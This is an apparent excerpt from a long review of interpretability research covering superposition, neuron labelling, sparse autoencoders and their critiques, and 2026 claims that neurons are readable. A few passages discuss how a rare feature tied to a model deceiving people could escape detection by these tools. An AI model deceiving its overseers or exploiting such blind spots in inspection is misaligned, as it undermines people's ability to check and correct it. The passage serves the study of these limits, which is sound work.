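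With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when features were active at least half the time. At somewhat lower frequencies, the three most important features each had a neuron to itself, and the next three shared the other two. When features were active 8% of the time or less, every neuron was polysemantic.

In another experiment, researchers trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The networks could do this approximately even when each neuron served several features, so superposition is useful for computation as well as storage. At moderate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Anyone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would think it had a single meaning. Researchers had noticed the same pattern in language models, where weaker activations often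 revealed additional meanings.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that some neurons respond to more than one feature, and superposition is a theory that would explain it. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to several. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y. Both respond to x and to y, but there are only two features for two neurons, and adding or subtracting their outputs recovers each feature exactly.

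A neuron can therefore look mixed for several other reasons:

- The layer has room for every feature, but the features lie along directions that do not match single neurons, as in the example above.
- The computation needs a mixture. A network can multiply x by y using the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, and it then needs neurons that respond to the sum and the difference.
- Training mixes features by accident. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions work in which noise, or a penalty meant to keep activations sparse, produced polysemantic neurons without any shortage of dimensions.
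- The network does not represent the features as directions. For instance, a weak activation might mean one thing and a strong activation another.
- The neuron has one meaning that the researcher fails to recognise. A neuron that responds to bats, dolphins and submarines would look polysemantic to someone who had never heard of sonar.

How researchers can separate features depends on why single neurons respond to several of them. If the features only lie at an angle to the neurons' axes, a rotation will separate them. Under superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation can separate them all. Researchers instead need to find more directions than there are neurons, which they try to do with sparse autoencoders.

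### From toy models to real networks

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results, though the Redwood team found that the conditions for superposition depend heavily on the choice of nonlinear function.

The toy model does not prove that superposition is widespread in real networks. Elhage and colleagues built in both of the crucial conditions by making the features sparse and supplying more of them than the network had dimensions. They also knew what the features were. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers can't simply count its features and compare the total with the number of neurons. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy model as a setting designed to encourage superposition, and cautions that the model's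 definition of a feature as a direction may break down in more realistic settings.

Superposition fits what researchers see in real networks. Clean and mixed neurons often occur in the same layer, as in the toy model. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that earlier layers detect. In language models, neurons in the early layers are extremely polysemantic, possibly because they have to distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch. These observations make superposition plausible, but Elhage and colleagues already knew about them, so they are weaker support than a successful prediction would be. The team expected superposition to carry over to real networks but was much less sure that the pentagons would.

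If the theory is right, it is harder to rule out a behaviour. A complete list of a network's features would help to show that none of them serves deception, but superposition makes that list hard to obtain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. However, "important" in the toy model means important for reducing the training error. A feature that is active only when a model deceives someone could matter a great deal to people, but if it were rare and hardly affected the training error, it would be a natural candidate for superposition.

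### Labels for 307,200 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 received examples from these texts, with the activations marked, and wrote a short label. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the label, predicted the neuron's activation on each word of other texts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect label would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

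Only about 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the project, says that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. The average score was 0.147 in one layer that the researchers examined closely. Scores fell in deeper layers and fell steeply in larger models.

A low score can have causes other than polysemanticity, though many people took these scores as evidence that most neurons are polysemantic. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and scores improved when it used counterexamples to revise its labels. OpenAI also noted that a neuron's behaviour might be too complicated for a short label, or might correspond to a concept that people have no word for. This method rarely found a good short label, but we can't tell from the scores how often one exists.

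High scores were unreliable as well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the texts that fitted its label, and only half of the texts it fired on fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

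Such labels could score well because the test used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but if 1% of texts contain "2001", there is a less than 5% chance that any of the five random texts will. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly points out that this kind of scoring favours labels that are too broad. For example, a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" may get the label "stop".

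Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons played the causal role their labels implied. In one type of test, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers set a neuron that supposedly represented years to the activation it had for a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the implied role. This is strong evidence against the labels, but weaker evidence that the neurons lack clear meanings, since a network may spread one concept over many neurons that each have a clear meaning.

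Labels based on a neuron's strongest activations also miss much of its influence on the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that this influence is spread fairly evenly across all inputs, including those that activate the neuron weakly. The paper therefore describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as some amount of "dog" plus some amount of "pet". Such a description may be readable even when no single phrase fits the neuron.

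Bills and colleagues had meanwhile tried to find something easier to label than neurons. They started from random directions in the same layer and alternated between asking GPT-4 for a label and adjusting the direction to fit it. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the procedure optimised only them for the score. But we would expect this result if features lie along directions that involve multiple neurons, and it encouraged researchers to stop labelling neurons and look for better directions.

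## Do learned dictionaries recover the network's own concepts?

Bills and colleagues searched for directions that GPT-4 could label. Later in 2023, researchers at Anthropic instead trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild a larger network's activations from a few entries in a dictionary of directions, then checked whether people could label the entries. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, as the theory of superposition holds, the dictionary also needs more entries than neurons. SAEs soon became the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, but by 2025 several groups had found serious problems with them.

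### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer's activation on some word is x, a list of D numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, compares x with F patterns, where F is usually much larger than D. It outputs one number for each dictionary entry:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The dot product wᵢ · x is large when x points along the pattern wᵢ, and the constant cᵢ sets how large it must be before the entry becomes active. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x from a constant b and the entries' directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

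x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the patterns, directions and constants to reduce the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which puts a price on every active entry, and λ sets the price.

The three directions in the toy model of superposition, which are 120 degrees apart, make a small dictionary with entries (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder uses the same directions as its patterns and all constants are zero, the dot products for x = (2, 0) are 2, −1 and −1. The entries' activations are therefore 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. Activations of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild the same point, because the three directions add up to zero. But the sparsity penalty would then be 5λ instead of 2λ, so training favors the description with one active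 entry.

The penalty also makes the SAE learn activations that are slightly too small. If λ is 0.2 and the correct activation is 2, an activation of 2 gives a loss of 0.4, all of it from the penalty. An activation of 1.9 gives a reconstruction error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.38, for a lower loss of 0.39. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

This objective doesn't refer to human concepts or to what the network later does with x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that an entry's effect on the output is a fair test of its label, because the SAE was not trained on those effects. They also preferred a simple encoder to stronger algorithms, which might recover features that the network itself cannot use.

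Papers usually call the dictionary entries "features". The name implies that an entry corresponds to a property the network itself represents, which is disputed.

### Arabic script, bridges and bugs

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. One author rated entries and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest. The median rating was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

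One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the data but 81% of the tokens (words or word fragments) that activated the entry. That share rose from 25% where the entry was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The entry missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", but a second entry fired there. Switching the first entry off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the entry at its highest value, the model continued in Arabic script. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found an Arabic entry whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first.

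*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of the model. An average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

A second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each of four entries with straightforward meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match with the label). Strong activations almost always matched the label, but weak ones often did not. For example, an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It was also the most active entry on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages such as Korean and Greek, and it responded to photographs, although the SAE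 was trained only on text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested steering by setting entries to artificial values while the model ran. When the bridge entry was set to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another entry responded to bugs in code. It fired on division by zero and on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its value while the model read correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. A third entry responded to functions that add. When the researchers turned it on while the model read a function that multiplies, the model said that the function returned the sum and that the result for 1 and 2 was 3.

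These experiments are much stronger evidence than a label alone, because the effects are specific and the researchers chose the labels without looking at those effects. The addition entry was also among the ten that contributed most when the unaltered model ran code containing an addition. But the examples are hand-picked, and setting an entry to several times its natural maximum can produce effects that the entry never has in ordinary use.

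### The same scores from untrained networks

A test of an interpretability method should give a worse result for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests of SAEs do this. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each. These included the ordinary trained model, the model before any training, and versions in which the trained weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the network received no consistent information about the text.

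They sampled 100 entries from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each entry, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the entry. Labels for the control scored little better than chance. But labels for the random networks often scored about as well as labels for the trained one, and the two sets of scores overlapped in the largest model. The reconstruction errors were also similar.

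The explanation seems to be that most entries in a random network are accurate but trivial. A random network still gives each token its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find an entry for the word "file" and a labelling model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation was spread across tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in random networks it stayed low.

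Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model. When they shuffled the weights, they found many entries for single tokens and could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in scores for small models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

This result means that a high average label score doesn't prove an SAE has found something the network learned. It is weaker evidence against the dictionary entries themselves, since the measure of spread did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Steering tests are also less affected, because an untrained network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

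### Different seeds, different entries

Some researchers had hoped to use SAEs to list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that it would never lie. This requires that a definite list exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. An algorithm then matched each entry in one dictionary with a partner in the other. They counted a pair as shared if comparing encoder patterns and comparing decoder directions both matched the same two entries, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

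Two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their 32,768 entries, and two trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of 131,000. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared entries were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but the closest entry in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. Any single SAE therefore misses many readable entries that another would have found.

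The overlap depends on the dictionary's design and size. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had reported that over 90% of entries were shared, but larger dictionaries agreed less, so scale does not seem to solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the network uses.

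Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the best reply so far. Across several models, layers and types of SAE, they estimated how likely each dictionary entry was to reappear when the SAE was retrained with a new random seed. The stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In an artificial example with known features, SAEs repeatedly found the same low-dimensional subspace of the activations but described it with different directions. Two surveyors could similarly map the same field using different axes, one pair running north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

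This defends the claim that SAEs find something real, but partly undermines the original aim. Researchers label and steer single directions, and if only the region is reproducible, each direction depends partly on the random seed. A low average effect also gives limited reassurance to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

### AxBench

An imperfect dictionary could still be the best available way to find or control a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, using 500 concepts for each test, taken from the labels of existing SAE entries. One task was to detect which passages contained a concept. The other was to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request.

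The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
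|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

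Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE on both tasks, and even counting words beat the SAE at detection. Potts, one of the researchers, defended interpretability research in general with arguments that did not depend on SAEs.

The simpler methods had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from examples of each concept, while the SAE had to rely on an automatic label that might be wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the SAE's dictionary entry, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels probably explain most of the gap on that task. Choosing the entry this way did not improve steering, so bad labels do not explain the gap there. The other methods also need someone to name the concept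 in advance, whereas an SAE might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is its main attraction.

In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also blamed the labels for the poor steering. They labelled entries by comparing each entry's activity with tags such as "baseball" that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept up to 50 of the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each entry. With labels from several of the forums, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow prompts, and they describe steering as controlled damage that is more useful for research than in products. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some entries with accurate labels and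 strong effects, but not that such entries are typical, because they selected the best matches.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even taken together, a dictionary's entries do not account for everything in a layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Variance is a crude measure, since a small part of the activation may have a large effect. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the activations of their one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The drop in performance was 21% of the drop from deleting the layer, and 5.5% with a dictionary 32 times as large. They warned against reading much into such percentages, since they expect each further gain to require more and more entries.

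*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The dictionary usually had entries for common concepts but not for rare ones. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Only about 12 million of their dictionary's 34 million entries ever became active in their sample, and the rest were "dead".

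Steering does not reveal this gap. As Jørgensen and Hansen explain, the method calculates the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, changes one entry, then adds the missing part back. So when Claude described itself as a bridge, its activations still included everything the dictionary had left out.

### Weak and strong linear representation

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents features as directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces the evidence back to early word vectors, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers found that linear probes could recover many properties from deeper networks, including the sentiment of a text and the state of a board game, though the board game looked like a counterexample until another team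 described the positions differently.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two claims that people often conflate. The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, while the strong form extends this to all or nearly all features. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form probably false. The hope of a complete catalogue of features depends on the strong form, and also on the assumption that people can understand each direction on its own.

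Smith doubts that the world divides into a natural stock of simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "greyhound" should count as a separate concept from "dog". Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large enough SAE may learn nine entries, one for each combination, and so hide the network's simpler scheme of six directions. Something like this may have happened in dictionaries trained on Claude, where the smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven.

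Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who tried to label the counter from the inputs that activate it would fail, but could easily understand it by reading the program.

Smith's most far-reaching argument, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it has searched through thousands of continuations, but it stores no reason for that preference. Similarly, a network could handle knights correctly through many small heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. On this view, the missing London boroughs do not prove that there are more entries for a larger SAE to find. Goals can also go unrepresented.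 Many animals act as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they have no representation of this aim.

Smith concedes that language models probably contain nothing like a chess program's search, so the example shows only what is possible. Even so, that possibility means the lack of a dictionary entry for deception would not guarantee that a model never deceives. An entry, if one exists, might still help to catch a model deceiving someone.

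### Circles instead of lines

Evidence from inside language models also counts against the strong form. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) broadens the definition of a feature to include those that occupy several dimensions, and develops a test for whether such a feature is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into independent one-dimensional parts. Clustering the entries of SAEs then revealed circular representations, a structure that the design of SAEs does not allow for.

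A circle is a useful way to represent the days of the week. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is about 51.4 degrees further round, adding three days means turning by 154.3 degrees, whatever the starting day. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, so three days later is 411.4 degrees, which is the same as 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday. A network that represented the days as seven unrelated directions would have to learn each of these sums separately.

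Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, defends a view of this kind in a 2026 interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He accepts a modest version of the linear hypothesis, that a linear probe can read a network's features. Such a probe can read the circle, because two weighted sums of the activations give a point's coordinates. Goodfire's researchers describe a network as a sparse mixture of small spaces, where the shape of each space determines what the network can do with it. Balsam rejects the view that a network is a collection of separate directions, each with a strength.

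On this account, steering often fails because it leaves the curve. The straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the inside of the circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the line's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the point for any day. Such activations rarely occur in the network, so it may produce nonsense. Goodfire had noticed in an earlier product that weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish, and Balsam now attributes this to leaving the curve. Balsam says that following the curve works far better and has let Goodfire control the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein that a model designs.

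Goodfire's replacement for the SAE, the block-sparse featurizer, still uses only a few entries at a time but gives each entry a short list of numbers instead of one. In a vision model, the entry for a rabbit has ears in one part of its space and the face in another. Features that need several numbers could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because an SAE is limited to straight lines and can divide a circle among them in many ways. Paulo and Belrose had already suggested that curved features might have this effect. However, the geometric work is recent, and most of the examples come from a company with a product to sell. A few well-chosen examples also do not show how much of a large model has such simple shapes.

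### Is the tool at fault, or the network?

On AxBench, where the SAE did badly, a single direction that Wu and colleagues trained on examples steered the model almost as well as LoRA. This is direct evidence that these concepts correspond to usable directions, so the SAE's failure doesn't show that networks lack legible representations. The detection scores are weaker evidence, because a method that only counted words did nearly as well.

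The disagreement between seeds is stronger evidence against a single true list of concepts than against legibility. At the level of single entries, it supports Williams and colleagues' doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, although a reproducible set of small spaces would give some support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's single idealised explanation. The network could still be legible without a single true list. If it stores the days of the week as a circle, for example, a person can understand the circle at least as easily as seven separate entries.

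Most of these failures come from assuming, in the SAE or its tests, that every feature is one-dimensional, that a flat list can hold them all, and that a label which predicts activations describes something the network learned. The activity that SAEs leave unexplained is harder to attribute to such assumptions. The sparsity penalty accounts for part of it, and better tools may recover more, but nobody has shown that all of it is interpretable. A better dictionary also would not find the kind of knowledge Smith describes, which a network has without representing it, so researchers would have to trace the network's computation to find that.

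## Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. After SAEs ran into trouble, several groups rechecked this belief. In 2026, teams from the research laboratory Transluce and Stanford University, from Goodfire, and from Anthropic reported that neurons in current language models are much easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Critics reply that the standard for calling a neuron readable has loosened, and that interpreting individual neurons would not be enough to understand the whole network.

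### A fairer contest with sparse autoencoders

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons it takes to account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should continue with "does", not "do". The score, m, is how much more strongly the model favours the right form than the wrong one.

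Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage, because most studies of circuits had used the final output of a block of neurons instead of the neurons' activations. A block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, and the activations are the outputs of σ. W₂ then blends all the neurons in the layer into each number of the final output, and nothing in the architecture encourages each of those numbers to have its own meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

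They also improved the way of choosing neurons. For each one they estimated

contribution = Δv × ∂m/∂v

where Δv is how much the neuron's activation changes when the subject switches between singular and plural, and ∂m/∂v is how much the score changes per unit of activation. If the activation rises by 2 and each unit adds 0.4 to the score, the contribution is 0.8. In a deep network this derivative can mislead, because it strictly holds only for tiny changes. The method they used, RelP, therefore calculates it on a simplified copy of the model, in which each nonlinear function acts as a fixed multiplier for the input at hand.

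The researchers picked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four versions of the task, then tested the choice on 40 new pairs in the original model. They held every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is the intact model's score and m_none is the score with every neuron held at its average. If m_full is 4, m_none is 0, and the circuit alone scores 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, holding only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should destroy the model's preference for the right verb.

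About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it mattered. Circuits made of SAE entries were no smaller for the same performance. The neurons also needed no extra training and left no unexplained remainder, because they are part of the model, not an approximation of it. This undermines one argument for SAEs, that neuron circuits would be impractically large. But a short list of neurons is readable only if someone can tell what each neuron does.

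Arora and colleagues tested questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, which require a model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The tracing method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. All the groups except "state" changed the model's answer in the way their names implied. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

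This is the kind of causal evidence that Huang and colleagues looked for in GPT-2 XL's labelled neurons and failed to find. However, the 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why researchers now count poles

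The "say a capital" neuron appears in the paper as L23/N8079−, which means neuron 8,079 of layer 23, on its negative side. Many current language models use gated neurons, which calculate two weighted sums of their inputs, g and u, and multiply them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive, so it works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u. For example, if g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2.

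The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation therefore pushes the model in one direction, and a negative activation in the opposite direction. These two sides are the neuron's poles, and they may respond to quite different things. Labeling them separately makes sense, but it changes the count. If a neuron responds to Texas on one side and to recipes on the other, researchers count one polysemantic neuron when they judge whole neurons and two clean units when they judge poles.

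### The cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped write *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, makes the boldest claims. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons.

The most famous of these neurons is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* presented it as a neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. Cammarata now thinks they share a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it fires for foxes but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.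 HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

The pool table and the bullet train are better evidence for this reading than the cats and cars, because they were not among the examples that the V shape had to explain. The Dobermann helps too, since a neuron for animal faces in general should respond to it. But the V shape is a less obvious match for cat legs. Even with the revised label, someone who sees the neuron fire knows only that something pointed is probably in the picture, and has to look elsewhere to find out whether it is a cat or a car.

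Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model. A quick insight can be correct, but people are also good at finding a common thread in any list. Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic account of Cammarata's essay, invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and then points out that Italy produces all of them. The example shows how a neuron that responds to one coherent category could seem to respond to a jumble, but a clever reader could also have found a similar link in a list that really was a jumble. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to test the neuron on new items. If it responds to Italian products, it should fire for Parmesan but not for a German sports car.

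Cammarata also withdraws the example that gave superposition its name. In *Zoom In*, a neuron for cars seemed to pass its information to several neurons that mainly detect dogs, as if the network were storing that information there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car information from that combination, so he sees no reason to think that anything is hidden in the network. He never saw a second example and knows of no published one. This removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition in a real network, but it does not affect the evidence from toy models, in which Elhage and colleagues could see the overlapping directions in the weights.

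### Growing instead of packing

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are mixed because a network has too few of them to give each feature its own. Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts out responding to one thing and extends to related things during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

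His main example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who hadn't followed the training would find that the finished neuron detects a pair of letters and an unrelated phrase, and would probably call it polysemantic, without seeing the two small, reasonable steps that connect them.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about small networks. If unrelated things share neurons because there are too few neurons, smaller networks should have stranger mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones had coarser concepts instead. For example, a small network would have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds.

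He also reports that almost no neuron in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. After he adopted newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, he counted 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons as easy to interpret. He changed neither the size of the model nor its training data, so a shortage of neurons cannot have been the whole reason the original ones were hard to interpret.

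These are the strongest results in the essay because they come from changing the network, not just observing it. But they concern an image classifier, and ImageNet has only 1,000 categories. A language model has to handle far more facts, most of them rare, and rarity makes superposition worthwhile in the toy models.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron shows why he and Cammarata can disagree about the same facts. Each step in its growth makes sense, but a long enough chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. Recursive generalisation would explain how "iy" and "do it yourself" came to share a neuron, but a reader who knew that history still couldn't tell which of the two the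 neuron is responding to now.

Cammarata answers that the network groups things it treats as similar, so a neuron's two or three meanings are best seen as related. He has come to think of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, a programmer's term for what determines which part of a program runs next. On this view, what a neuron lets through matters more than whether its inputs fit a single word. This may well be a better way to think about neurons, but it gives up some of what researchers originally hoped to get from a label.

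### From 1.7% to 70% to 90%

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, counting those that also have minor offshoots. That figure attracted the most attention. About 7% do two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

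Cammarata contrasts this with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, calls the work an important update but objects that the two percentages are not comparable. They come from different models, judged with different tools and by different standards:

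| Network | Units judged | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | The most generous measure of whether a label predicts activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The second audit of GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times reports, helps to separate these differences. Because the network has not changed since 2023, its neurons cannot have become cleaner, and the whole rise from 1.7 to 70% must come from better tools or a different standard. Chance explains little of it, because a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The further rise from 70 to 90% could reflect cleaner neurons in newer models, as Cammarata believes, but counting poles might also have contributed.

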